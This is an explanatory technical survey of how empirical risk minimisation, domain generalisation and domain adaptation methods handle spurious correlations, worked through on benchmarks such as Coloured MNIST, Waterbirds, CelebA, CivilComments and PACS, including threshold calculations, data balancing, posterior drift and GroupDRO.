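# Domain generalisation and domain adaptation on spurious-correlation benchmarks: when does plain empirical risk minimisation win?

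## What do the three approaches have to work with, and what is a spurious-correlation benchmark?

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples how to sort new inputs into categories. Domain generalisation and domain adaptation are two families of methods for cases where the new inputs come from a different source than the examples, such as another hospital or camera. Researchers compare both with ordinary training, which makes no provision for the change. Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly every waterbird in its training photographs has a lake or the sea behind it, while nearly every landbird has a forest. The model can score very well by detecting water, but it would then probably mistake a duck in the woods for a landbird.

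Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this case into a dataset, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a rule based only on the background is right for 95% of the images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears on water and on land equally often, so the same rule is right for half the images, no better than chance.

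The background is a spurious attribute because it predicts the label in the source data (the labelled training data), but its relation to the label changes in the target data (the data on which people will use the model). The shape of the bird is a core feature because its relation to the label stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore partly a judgement about deployment. Someone who has only the Waterbirds training images and does not know where the model will be used has no statistical reason to distrust the background.

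### Three ways to train

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way. It picks the model *f* with the smallest average loss over all labelled examples, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write as

(1/*n*) · Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th input, *y*ᵢ its label, *n* the number of examples, and ℓ a loss function that measures how wrong a single prediction is. A user cares about the expected loss on new data. The average loss over the training set is an estimate of it, and a good one if the new data follow the same distribution as the training data.

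A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. ERM pools the examples from all domains, and its formula does not include where each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this discards information. Their example is MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. After the shuffle, nobody can tell which patterns held for every writer and which held for only some.

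A domain generalisation (DG) method receives labelled data from several source domains, kept separate, and has to produce a model for a target domain without any labels or inputs from it. This can only work if something stays the same between the sources and the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that DG methods differ in what they assume to be constant and in how they estimate it from the source domains.

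In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), as usually defined, the method gets labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target, and aims to predict well on the target (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). This setting is often realistic, because images are cheap to collect but expensive to have a pathologist label. For a tumour-detection task, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) supplies 600,030 unlabelled tissue images from the target hospital, all separate from the labelled test images.

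| Approach | Source labels | Domain labels | Unlabelled target inputs | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | yes | ignored | no | no |
| DG | yes | yes | no | no |
| UDA | yes | only "source" or "target" is required | yes | no |

Waterbirds does not fit the table neatly, because it has one training set instead of several domains, and every combination of bird and background occurs in that set. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, calls this situation subpopulation shift and distinguishes it from domain generalisation. It treats all data as a mixture of distributions *P*_d with weights *q*_d. In domain generalisation the test domains are absent from training, whereas in subpopulation shift they are all present and only the weights change. Researchers who want to run a DG method on such data usually treat the subpopulations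 as domains, so someone must first annotate the spurious attribute.

### What can change between source and target

*P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of a label given an input. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but *P*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, a clinic with older patients sees different scans, but a given scan still indicates the same diagnosis. Label frequencies can also change while each category looks the same as before, as when flu becomes more common in winter. Posterior drift is a change in *P*(*y*|*x*) itself, so the same input has different label probabilities in the two domains. Spurious-correlation benchmarks are named for a fourth change, in the correlation between an attribute and the label. Depending on the dataset, this change can amount to covariate shift or posterior drift.

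Coloured MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made for the purpose, shows the second possibility. They built it in three steps:

1. Each digit image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 25% the label flips. The flipped version is the final label, the one that the model has to predict.
3. The image gets a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that the colour flips with a probability that depends on the domain: 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

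The agreement rate of a binary feature is the share of examples in which it matches the true label. The digit's agreement rate is 75% in every domain, while the colour's is 90% and 80% in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits per image, one for the class of the digit and one for the colour. Those bits and their agreement rates describe the dataset fully enough for most theoretical purposes.

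Take an image in which digit and colour both point to label 1, and assume that the two labels are equally common. In the training domain with 90% colour agreement, the probability that its label really is 1 is

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 96%

and in the test domain it is

(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 25%.

The best prediction for an identical image reverses between that training domain and the test domain, which is posterior drift. The distribution of inputs also changes, though less visibly. Digit and colour indicate the same label in 70% of that training domain's images and in 30% of the test domain's. Red and green are equally common in every domain, and so are the two labels.

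In Waterbirds, at least in principle, *P*(*y*|*x*) is the same in training and test, because a bird in plain view determines the label whatever the background. The shift consists only in some combinations of bird and background becoming more common. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds both kinds of shift from the same digits. In some of its Coloured MNIST variants, *P*(*y*|*x*) differs between domains, as above. In another, the label follows from the digit without noise, colour is correlated with the label only through the selection of examples, and *P*(*y*|*x*) is the same in every domain. Under covariate shift, a single model can be the best possible one in both source and target. Under posterior drift, the best predictor for the source, if it uses the whole image, is the wrong one for the target, so a method has to give up some source accuracy on purpose.

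### New kinds of input, or old attributes with a new meaning

Not every domain shift involves a spurious attribute. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, one of the standard DG datasets, which has 9,991 images of seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). A model is trained on three of the domains and tested on the fourth. A model trained without sketches may well fail on them, but the reason is that sketches are new to it, rather than that a shortcut it learned in training has become misleading.

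Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, put this difference into a formula. They consider the features of an input that do not determine its label, such as colour, style or background, and write *p*(*z*) and *q*(*z*) for how common a feature value *z* is in the training and the test data. These values fall into two sets. The set *S* holds the values that occur in only one of the two, and the set *T* those that occur in both. Diversity shift is the amount of probability that sits on unshared values:

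½ ∫_S |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*

Correlation shift concerns the shared values and measures how far their relation to the label has moved:

½ ∫_T √(*p*(*z*) · *q*(*z*)) · Σ_y |*p*(*y*|*z*) − *q*(*y*|*z*)| d*z*

where the square root keeps values that hardly ever occur in one of the datasets from counting for much. The definitions assume that label frequencies are equal in training and test, which reweighting can usually arrange.

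In Coloured MNIST, both colours occur in training and test, so the diversity shift for colour is zero. If the two training domains are the same size, 85% of red images have label 1 in training but 10% do at test, a gap of 75 percentage points. The same holds for green images and label 0. In PACS, by contrast, the pencil lines on white paper in a sketch have no counterpart among the photographs, so they have no earlier relation to the label that could have changed.

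For real images nobody can list the feature values, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities. They train a neural network to tell training data from test data, take the features that it has learned, estimate how densely each dataset covers the space of those features, and sort regions into *S* or *T* by whether the product of the two densities is close to zero. How close counts as close is a choice, and the resulting numbers are best read as rough positions on a map. The map is fairly clear all the same, since most datasets lie near one axis or the other. PACS and Camelyon17 show mainly diversity shift, Coloured MNIST and a modified version of CelebA mainly correlation shift. (The distinction has practical weight: most of the algorithms that Ye and colleagues tried could beat ERM on at most one of the two groups.)

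Camelyon17, in the version that Koh and colleagues prepared, is the medical counterpart to PACS. The model has to decide whether a 96 by 96 pixel patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node contains tumour tissue. The patches come from five hospitals. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) counts 302,436 of them from the three source hospitals and 85,054 from the target hospital. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that most of the variation between hospitals comes from staining, the dyeing of the tissue. Since Koh and colleagues balanced the two classes, knowing the hospital does not help a model predict the label. To the extent that the stain is a property of the hospital, it is therefore a nuisance that looks different in the target rather than a shortcut.

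Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed the same divide inside DomainBed, their collection of seven DG datasets. In six of them, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how an image maps to its label. The domain affects the mapping itself only in Coloured MNIST, so an average over all seven datasets is limited evidence about spurious attributes.

### The spurious-correlation datasets

A spurious-correlation benchmark is a dataset with a known attribute that predicts the label in training, and a test that exposes models that rely on that attribute. The test can be a domain where the correlation has vanished or reversed, as in Coloured MNIST. More often it is a separate score for each combination of label and spurious attribute, called a group.

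Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. These are 5% of the waterbirds, so there must be roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, and about 180 of the landbirds have water behind them. The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, is balanced in the same way as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to compare methods under stable settings, but they warn that in practice a validation set split from the training data would be as skewed as that data.

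CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has the advantage that its images are natural rather than composites. The task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, less than 1%, show blond men. A model can therefore do well on average while treating signs of maleness as evidence of dark hair. The disadvantage of natural data is that nobody can generate more examples of the rare group, so the test set is limited to those already in the collection.

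In CivilComments, the model classifies comments on online news articles as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, regardless of who wrote it. There are eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues' version has 269,038 training comments and 133,782 test comments, with no article in both sets. In the test set, 32% of comments that mention Black people are toxic (1,537 toxic and 3,335 non-toxic), compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. The training data have similar proportions, so a model can gain accuracy by treating the word "Black" as a sign of toxicity, but this makes it more likely to misclassify non-toxic comments that use the word. The eight identities and two labels give sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.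 The smallest group in the test set, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 comments.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

The rule that uses only the background has 95% accuracy on the Waterbirds training distribution, but it is always right on two groups and always wrong on the other two. A model that misclassifies every waterbird on land and gets everything else right has an average accuracy of almost 99% when groups are weighted as in training. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0% in both cases.

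Worst-group accuracy is also useful because it is a lower bound, up to sampling error, on accuracy for any target that contains the same groups in different proportions. Accuracy on such a target is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The bound may not hold if the target contains something new, such as a bird against a city skyline, or if the members of a group look different from before.

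Researchers report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy because a method can raise accuracy on a rare group while making more errors on the common ones, which would hurt users whose data resemble the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports both for Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. The Waterbirds test set is balanced, so a plain average over it would describe a population unlike the training data. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set.

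Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. It depends on the smallest samples in the dataset, which is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set and Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the CivilComments test set. A low value also does not prove that a model uses the spurious attribute, because some groups may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues raise this possibility for CivilComments, where annotators might disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. Some groups are too small to test this by training a separate model on them. Label errors can cause similar problems, and a few are enough to matter in a Waterbirds training group of 56 images. The 2025 work on hierarchical ambiguity sets also tests on a copy of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

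## When does training on pooled data rely on a spurious attribute, and when does it stop?

Any feature, core or spurious, lowers the average loss if it predicts the label in the pooled training data, even if it doesn't in the target domain. One would therefore expect ERM to rely on a spurious attribute as long as that attribute is the better predictor in the pool, and to drop it once the core feature predicts better. For Coloured MNIST, a back-of-the-envelope calculation shows where the switch should happen. It is not a published theorem, but it can be checked against existing experiments.

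### The threshold on Coloured MNIST

Each image can be described by two bits, the class of the digit (its shape) and its colour. The shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The colour agrees with the label at a rate *p* in the pooled training data. If the two usual training domains are equally large, *p* = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Shape and colour are independent given the label, because their errors come from separate random flips. This stays true after pooling because the shape's agreement rate does not vary between domains.

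Take a red 3. Its colour points to label 1 and its shape to label 0. Either the label is 1 and the shape misleads, or the label is 0 and the colour misleads. With equally common labels, the probabilities of these two cases are proportional to *p* × 0.25 and (1 − *p*) × 0.75. The best classifier picks the likelier case, so it follows the colour if

*p* × 0.25 > (1 − *p*) × 0.75, which means *p* > 0.75.

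If *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75, the best classifier uses the shape. Below 0.25, the colour is again the stronger clue, but the best classifier predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates.

At *p* = 0.85, training on the pooled data favours colour over shape. When the two bits conflict, colour is right 65% of the time, and a classifier that follows it is 85% accurate on the pooled data, ten percentage points more than one that follows shape. In the test domain, where colour matches the label 10% of the time, the same classifier is 10% accurate.

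Adding a third training domain of equal size with colour agreement *q* changes the pooled rate to (0.9 + 0.8 + *q*)/3, which is below 0.75 when *q* is below 0.55. In theory, random colours (*q* = 0.5) are therefore enough, and the new domain does not have to reverse the correlation. A smaller domain has to differ more from the other two. Images with random colours need to make up about 29% of the pooled data, but images coloured as in the test domain need to make up only about 13%. A domain with *q* = 0.7 would have to supply two thirds of the data, and one with *q* of 0.75 or more cannot bring the pooled rate below 0.75 at any size.

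### Does ERM behave as the calculation predicts?

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, ran experiments that happen to test this. Besides the usual three domains, they tried two sets of four, one adding a domain with 70% colour agreement and the other a domain with 20%. The predicted threshold of 55% lies between the two. In each set, they held out one domain for testing and trained on the rest. The pooled rates below assume domains of equal size.

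| Colour agreement in the training domains | Pooled *p* | Best pooled rule | Colour agreement in the target | Predicted accuracy | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45 | shape | 0.9 | 75% | 71.8% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | shape | 0.8 | 75% | 72.8% |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | colour | 0.1 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | colour | 0.1 | 10% | 16.3% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | shape | 0.1 | 75% | 52.6% |
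| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | shape | 0.2 | 75% | 64.2% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | shape | 0.7 | 75% | 73.3% |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | shape | 0.8 | 75% | 67.0% |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.37 | shape | 0.9 | 75% | 58.4% |

The first three rows fit well. They also explain why ERM fails on only one of the three usual test domains. When the training data include the reversed domain, pooled colour agreement is near 50%, so shape is the better predictor.

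For the remaining rows, Salaudeen and Koyejo chose models by their accuracy on held-out target data, so that poor model selection could not obscure the result. This favours ERM, raising its accuracy on the reversed domain from 10.0% to 26.5% with the two usual training domains. The 16.3% in the fourth row is below that 26.5%, so the extra domain with 70% agreement did not help, as predicted. The domain with 20% agreement did help, but the resulting 52.6% is still far below 75%, and is about what a model would get if it followed the shape on two thirds of the images and the colour on the rest.

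The two rows with *p* = 0.60 show that ERM still makes some use of colour. Both have the same mix of training domains, and a model that used only shape would score 75% on both targets. ERM scored 73.3% where colour mostly agrees with the label and 64.2% where it mostly disagrees. The threshold therefore predicts the right direction, but reliance on colour fades gradually as *p* approaches 0.5 instead of ending at 0.75.

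GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss, reached 71.4% in the setting where ERM reached 52.6%, so the shape was not too hard to learn from these data either.

### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold describes the best possible classifier with unlimited data. Near the threshold, whether the classifier follows shape or colour hardly affects the average loss. For example, with a third domain of random colours, following the shape gives 75% accuracy on the pool and following the colour gives 73.3%, so training on a finite number of images could easily miss the difference.

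The rule behind the threshold applies to any two binary features that are independent given the label, provided that labels are balanced and both features beat chance. The best classifier follows whichever feature agrees with the label more often. In Waterbirds, the bird in principle agrees with the label 100% of the time and the background 95%, so the best classifier on the pooled data would ignore the background, however rare waterbirds are. Yet ERM does much worse on some groups than on others, so part of the explanation must lie in how models learn from finite data.

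*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one mechanism with a logistic regression on artificial data. The data have one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. The core feature alone would separate the classes with an error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. The spurious feature has a correlation of only 0.8 with the label, but it has four times the scale of the core feature, which makes it faster to learn. ERM uses the spurious feature to separate the majority examples, and the model would then misclassify the minority examples if it used that feature alone. It memorises them instead, because with so many noise features, some combination happens to identify each one. Training error falls to zero, but the noise features don't help with new minority examples, and the model misclassifies many of them.

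A deep network could presumably memorise the 56 waterbirds on land the same way. Its average loss would then be very low, even though it had learned little about what those birds have in common.

Salaudeen and Koyejo's modified version of PACS isolates the other factor, which is how easy each feature is to learn. They reduced the seven categories to two classes, urban (dog, guitar, house, person) and non-urban (elephant, giraffe, horse). Two domains mix cartoons and art paintings: in one, all urban images are cartoons and all non-urban images are paintings, and in the other the styles are swapped. The third domain consists of ordinary photographs. When ERM trained on one mixed domain plus the photographs, its accuracy on the other mixed domain was 31.2% in one direction and 42.8% in the other. Style and object both predict the class perfectly within the mixed training domain, so the loss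 there is no lower for using one than the other, and the learned models evidently relied on style. Adding photographs did not prevent this, because they contain neither style and so leave the link between style and class intact. After training on both mixed domains, where that link cancels out, ERM had 97.6% accuracy on the photographs.

### Balancing the data

If the trouble comes from *p*, one remedy is to leave the loss function alone and change the training data until *p* is close to 0.5. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, do this without anyone having to annotate the spurious attribute, though they do need domain labels. Their method has two stages:

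1. A network learns to guess which domain an image came from, given the image's label and a representation that the network extracts from the image. In Coloured MNIST only the colour helps with this, so the representation comes to encode colour.
2. For each training image, the method looks for the image with the most similar representation but the opposite label, and adds it to the batch. A red image with label 1 gets a red partner with label 0.

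Within such pairs the colour no longer predicts the label. ERM on the balanced batches reached 69.7% on the reversed test domain, compared with 10.0% for ordinary ERM. Li and colleagues also balanced the validation data in the same way. With balanced validation but unbalanced training, accuracy was 30.7%, so most of the improvement came from balancing the training data.

The first stage depends on differences between the source domains. Among images with label 1, a red one has a 53% probability of coming from the domain with 90% agreement, compared with 33% for a green one. The network can learn to encode colour from this gap. If colour agreed with the label at the same rate in both source domains, there would be no gap, and the method could not identify colour as the attribute to balance.

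When group labels are available, balancing is much simpler. Idrissi and colleagues compared two ways of balancing groups on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from small groups more often. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, because pairs with one are more likely to be contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent.

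| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted groups | Subsampled groups | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |

Subsampling leaves only 224 (4 × 56) of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and about 5,500 of 162,770 on CelebA, yet accuracy on the worst group rises by 3.6 and 5.9 points, respectively. GroupDRO is clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the rarity of negation words, which occur in about 7% of the pairs.

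In the artificial example above, reweighting led to a good classifier only if training stopped at the right moment, a weakness that subsampling mostly avoids. Once a model has memorised every minority example, it fits them perfectly, so extra weight on them changes little. After subsampling, there is no minority left to memorise. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for support vector machines and under conditions on the data that include heavy tails, discarding examples until all groups are equally large lowers the worst-group error.

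Idrissi and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose settings for every method in the table, including ERM. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy falls by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 10.4 points for subsampling across the four datasets.

### What pooling gives up

So far the aim has been to make the classifier ignore colour. But colour predicts the label very well in each of the three usual domains, as long as one knows which colour usually goes with which label in that domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a classifier can gain from knowing this.

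They treat the domain *D* as a random draw from a distribution over domains, and *D* in turn produces inputs *X* and labels *Y*. At test time the classifier is not given *D*, but it may have metadata *M* with partial information about *D*. For a review website, *D* could be the reviewer and *M* other texts by the same person. Pooled ERM trains a classifier *f*(*x*). Domain-informed ERM minimises the same average loss, but its classifier *f*(*x*, *m*) also takes the metadata as input, both in training and at test time.

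The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with the information it receives. There are three of them here:

R_pool = E[1 − max_k P(*Y* = *k* | *X*)]

R_DI = E[1 − max_k P(*Y* = *k* | *X*, *M*)]

R_full = E[1 − max_k P(*Y* = *k* | *X*, *D*)]

More information cannot hurt the best classifier, so R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full. Suppose that the three usual domains of Coloured MNIST are equally likely, which makes *p* = 0.6. The best pooled classifier then predicts from the shape, and R_pool is 25%. Let *M* be a bit that indicates whether the colours are reversed. The best domain-informed classifier predicts from the colour and flips its prediction when the colours are reversed. Its error rates in the three domains are 10%, 20% and 10%, so R_DI is 13.3%. R_full is also 13.3%, because knowing the exact domain would not change any prediction.

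Pooling loses nothing when a single function of *x* is the best classifier in every domain, a condition Zhu and colleagues call the universal Bayes classifier. All three Bayes risks are then equal. They argue that this condition holds for datasets such as PACS, where a horse has the same label whether it is photographed or sketched, and that it explains why pooled ERM is so hard to beat on standard image benchmarks. The condition also holds whenever the domains have no inputs in common, because the domain can then be determined from the input.

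Metadata can still help under this condition if the model is too simple. Suppose the input is a single number. In the first domain it lies between 0 and 2 and the label changes at 1; in the second it lies between 4 and 6 and the label changes at 5. A flexible classifier gets everything right without metadata. A linear classifier has only one threshold, and setting it at 1 misclassifies half of the second domain. With the domain as an extra input, the linear classifier can shift its threshold between domains and make no errors. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of advantage vanishes as the class of models becomes more expressive.

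Like the 0.75 threshold, the condition concerns only the best possible classifier, and ERM can fall short of that, as it does on Waterbirds.

Under posterior drift, by contrast, pooling has a cost that no amount of data removes. The theorem has two parameters. The first, *γ*, measures how clear-cut the best predictions are: for every input and every value of the metadata, the most probable label must lead the runner-up by at least *γ*. The second, *ε*, measures how much the metadata matter. Take a random input and draw two values of the metadata independently from those that can occur with it. The best predictions for the two values must differ with probability at least *ε*. Under these conditions

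R_pool − R_DI ≥ *γε*/2.

The proof relies on the pooled classifier giving only one answer per input. If the best answers for two draws of the metadata differ, the pooled answer is not the best prediction for at least one of them. It therefore differs from the best domain-informed prediction with probability at least *ε*/2, and each difference increases the expected loss by at least *γ*.

In the example with one bit of metadata, the smallest margin, *γ*, is about 0.31. It occurs when an image from a domain with normal colours has conflicting shape and colour, in which case the colour is right 65% of the time and the shape 35%. Since *ε* is about 0.39, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 6 percentage points. The true gain is 11.7 points, which exceeds the bound because the bound applies the smallest margin everywhere.

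### Annotators, reviewers and image styles

Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of ERM on three tasks. In the first, annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, and each annotator counts as a domain. This task has the strongest posterior drift of the three because people disagree about the labels. For the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", two of five annotators chose "very positive", two "somewhat positive" and one "very negative". A classifier that sees only the sentence can match at most two of the five. The training set has 59,235 sentences and 1,481 annotators, and the test set has 1,419 sentences and 878 annotators. Pooled ERM with BERT, a pretrained language model, had 49.1% accuracy. Adding the text of the annotator's demographic profile after the sentence raised accuracy to 90.5%.

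That number is surprising for a task on which people disagree so much. Demographic background may almost determine how someone rates a sentence, but the profile can also identify individual annotators. It has twelve fields, including age, race, income, education, politics, employment, where the person grew up and where they live now. Even with only three possible values per field, there would be more than 500,000 combinations for 1,481 annotators. If the test annotators also appear in the training data, the model can learn the habits of individuals, and the experiment no longer measures generalisation to new domains. Zhu and colleagues do not state whether the two sets of annotators overlap, though they explicitly describe the test reviewers in the review task as unseen.

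Their other results on this dataset narrow the possible explanations but do not settle which is right. With a frozen language model and a linear classifier on top, adding the profile improved accuracy by less than one point (45.9% to 46.4% with one language model, 43.1% to 43.9% with another). With a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, the gains were 23 and 30 points. A linear classifier can use the profile only to shift its scores by the same amount for every sentence, so the larger gains must come from particular combinations of sentence and person rather than from some groups being generally more positive. They could reflect real differences in how groups read certain sentences, or individual people's habits that the model learned.

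Overlap between training and test annotators may not fully explain the 90.5%, though. An earlier method that learns a separate representation for each annotator should also benefit from recurring annotators, yet it reached only 64.6% with BERT. Testing only on annotators absent from training would show how much of the 90.5% remains without overlap. Until someone reports such a test, the figure is weak evidence for domain generalisation.

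The Amazon task is the cleaner test. Each domain is a reviewer, with 1,252 in the training set and 1,334 different ones in the test set, and the model predicts a review's star rating from its text. It also gets 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, as metadata. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Both gains are small, and the first is about as large as the uncertainty that Zhu and colleagues give for pooled ERM (±1.1 points over three runs). A person's writing style may be only weakly related to how generously they rate.

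On PACS, where the theory predicts no lasting benefit, the metadata were short descriptions of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". A linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large pretrained model, had 98.6% accuracy with and without them. With two other pretrained models, the descriptions helped the small versions more than the large ones. They added 1.4 points for the small DINOv2 and 0.3 for the large one, and 1.6 points for the small DINOv3 and 0.8 for the large one. The middle-sized DINOv3 gained the most (2.7 points), so the gain does not always shrink as the model grows, but the results broadly fit the claim that metadata compensate for limited models.

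### How many domains are enough?

The third domain in Coloured MNIST helped because it happened to have the right colours. Someone who collects data from hospitals or annotators cannot choose the correlations, so they need to know how many domains to sample. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, answer this for binary classification under two assumptions. First, the source domains and any new domains are drawn independently at random from the same distribution over domains. Second, some classifier in the model class has acceptably low error on every domain. They assume nothing about how the domains resemble each other.

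The goal is a classifier whose error stays below a threshold *τ* on all but a small share of new domains. Dwork and colleagues point out that this is stricter than requiring a low average error, because an average of 25% could mean perfect predictions on three quarters of the domains and only wrong predictions on the rest.

Unlike pooled ERM, their algorithm picks the classifier whose highest error on any source domain is as low as possible. In Coloured MNIST with the two usual training domains, the colour's highest error is 20% and the shape's is 25%, so this min-max rule still chooses colour. Adding the domain with 70% agreement raises the colour's highest error to 30%, so the min-max rule switches to shape, whereas the pooled rule stays with colour at *p* = 0.80. The size of the new domain does not matter as long as it is large enough to measure the error. GroupDRO has a similar objective,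 and its results in Salaudeen and Koyejo's experiments are consistent with this. With models chosen on held-out target data, its accuracy on the reversed domain rose from 26.0% with the usual two training domains to 36.4% with the 70% domain added, while ERM's fell from 26.5% to 16.3%. Even so, 36.4% is far below the 75% that shape alone would give.

The number of domains a learner needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains on which the model class can produce every pattern of success and failure, where success means an error below *τ* − *α*, failure means an error above *τ*, and *α* is a safety margin. With *τ* = 0.4 and *α* = 0.1, consider the Coloured MNIST domains with 90% and 10% colour agreement. A classifier that follows the colour succeeds only on the first domain, one that follows the opposite of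 the colour succeeds only on the second, one that follows the shape succeeds on both, and one that follows the opposite of the shape fails on both. All four patterns occur, so the dimension is at least 2. For classifiers that use only these two bits, it is exactly 2, because their error changes linearly with the colour agreement and so none of them can succeed on two domains and fail on one between them.

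Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the required number of domains that follow this dimension up to logarithmic factors. They also relate it to the VC dimension *d*, a standard measure of the complexity of a model class (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). The domain shattering dimension is at most of order *d* log(1/*α*), and some model classes and families of domains reach that order. Any class that can learn from a single domain in the standard theory can therefore also learn to generalise across domains, given enough of them. For deep networks, whose VC dimension is enormous, this bound would demand far more domains than anyone has. The actual requirement can be much lower if the domains are similar. (Invariant risk minimisation, a DG method, has a demand of its own and can fail unless there are more domains than spurious features.)

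The assumption of random sampling matters most when the spurious correlation rarely reverses. If one domain in ten has reversed colours, two randomly drawn source domains will include no reversed domain 81% of the time, and it takes 22 domains to bring that probability below 10%. PACS offers three source domains and Coloured MNIST two, and neither benchmark's domains were drawn at random.

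## How do domain generalisation methods use labelled domains, and what must hold for them to work?

The min-max rule that Dwork and colleagues analysed needs domain labels because it compares a classifier's errors on different domains. Other domain generalisation methods use these labels differently, and each makes its own assumption about how the target will differ from the sources. Coloured MNIST is a convenient test case. In its two usual training domains, predicting the label from colour gives error rates of 10% and 20%, while predicting it from shape gives 25% in both. To succeed, a method has to rely on shape even though colour is the better predictor in each training domain.

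In the formulas below, R_e(*f*) is the average loss of a model *f* on domain *e*.

### GroupDRO: the worst group's loss

GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

min_f max_g R_g(*f*)

The groups *g* can be domains or, as in Waterbirds, combinations of label and spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues solve this with a weight *q*_g for each group. The weights start out equal and add up to 1, and every training step changes them:

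1. Draw an example from some group *g* and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply *q*_g by exp(*η*ℓ), where *η* is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model on this example, with the size of the update multiplied by *q*_g.

A group whose loss stays high gains weight exponentially until the model improves on it. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

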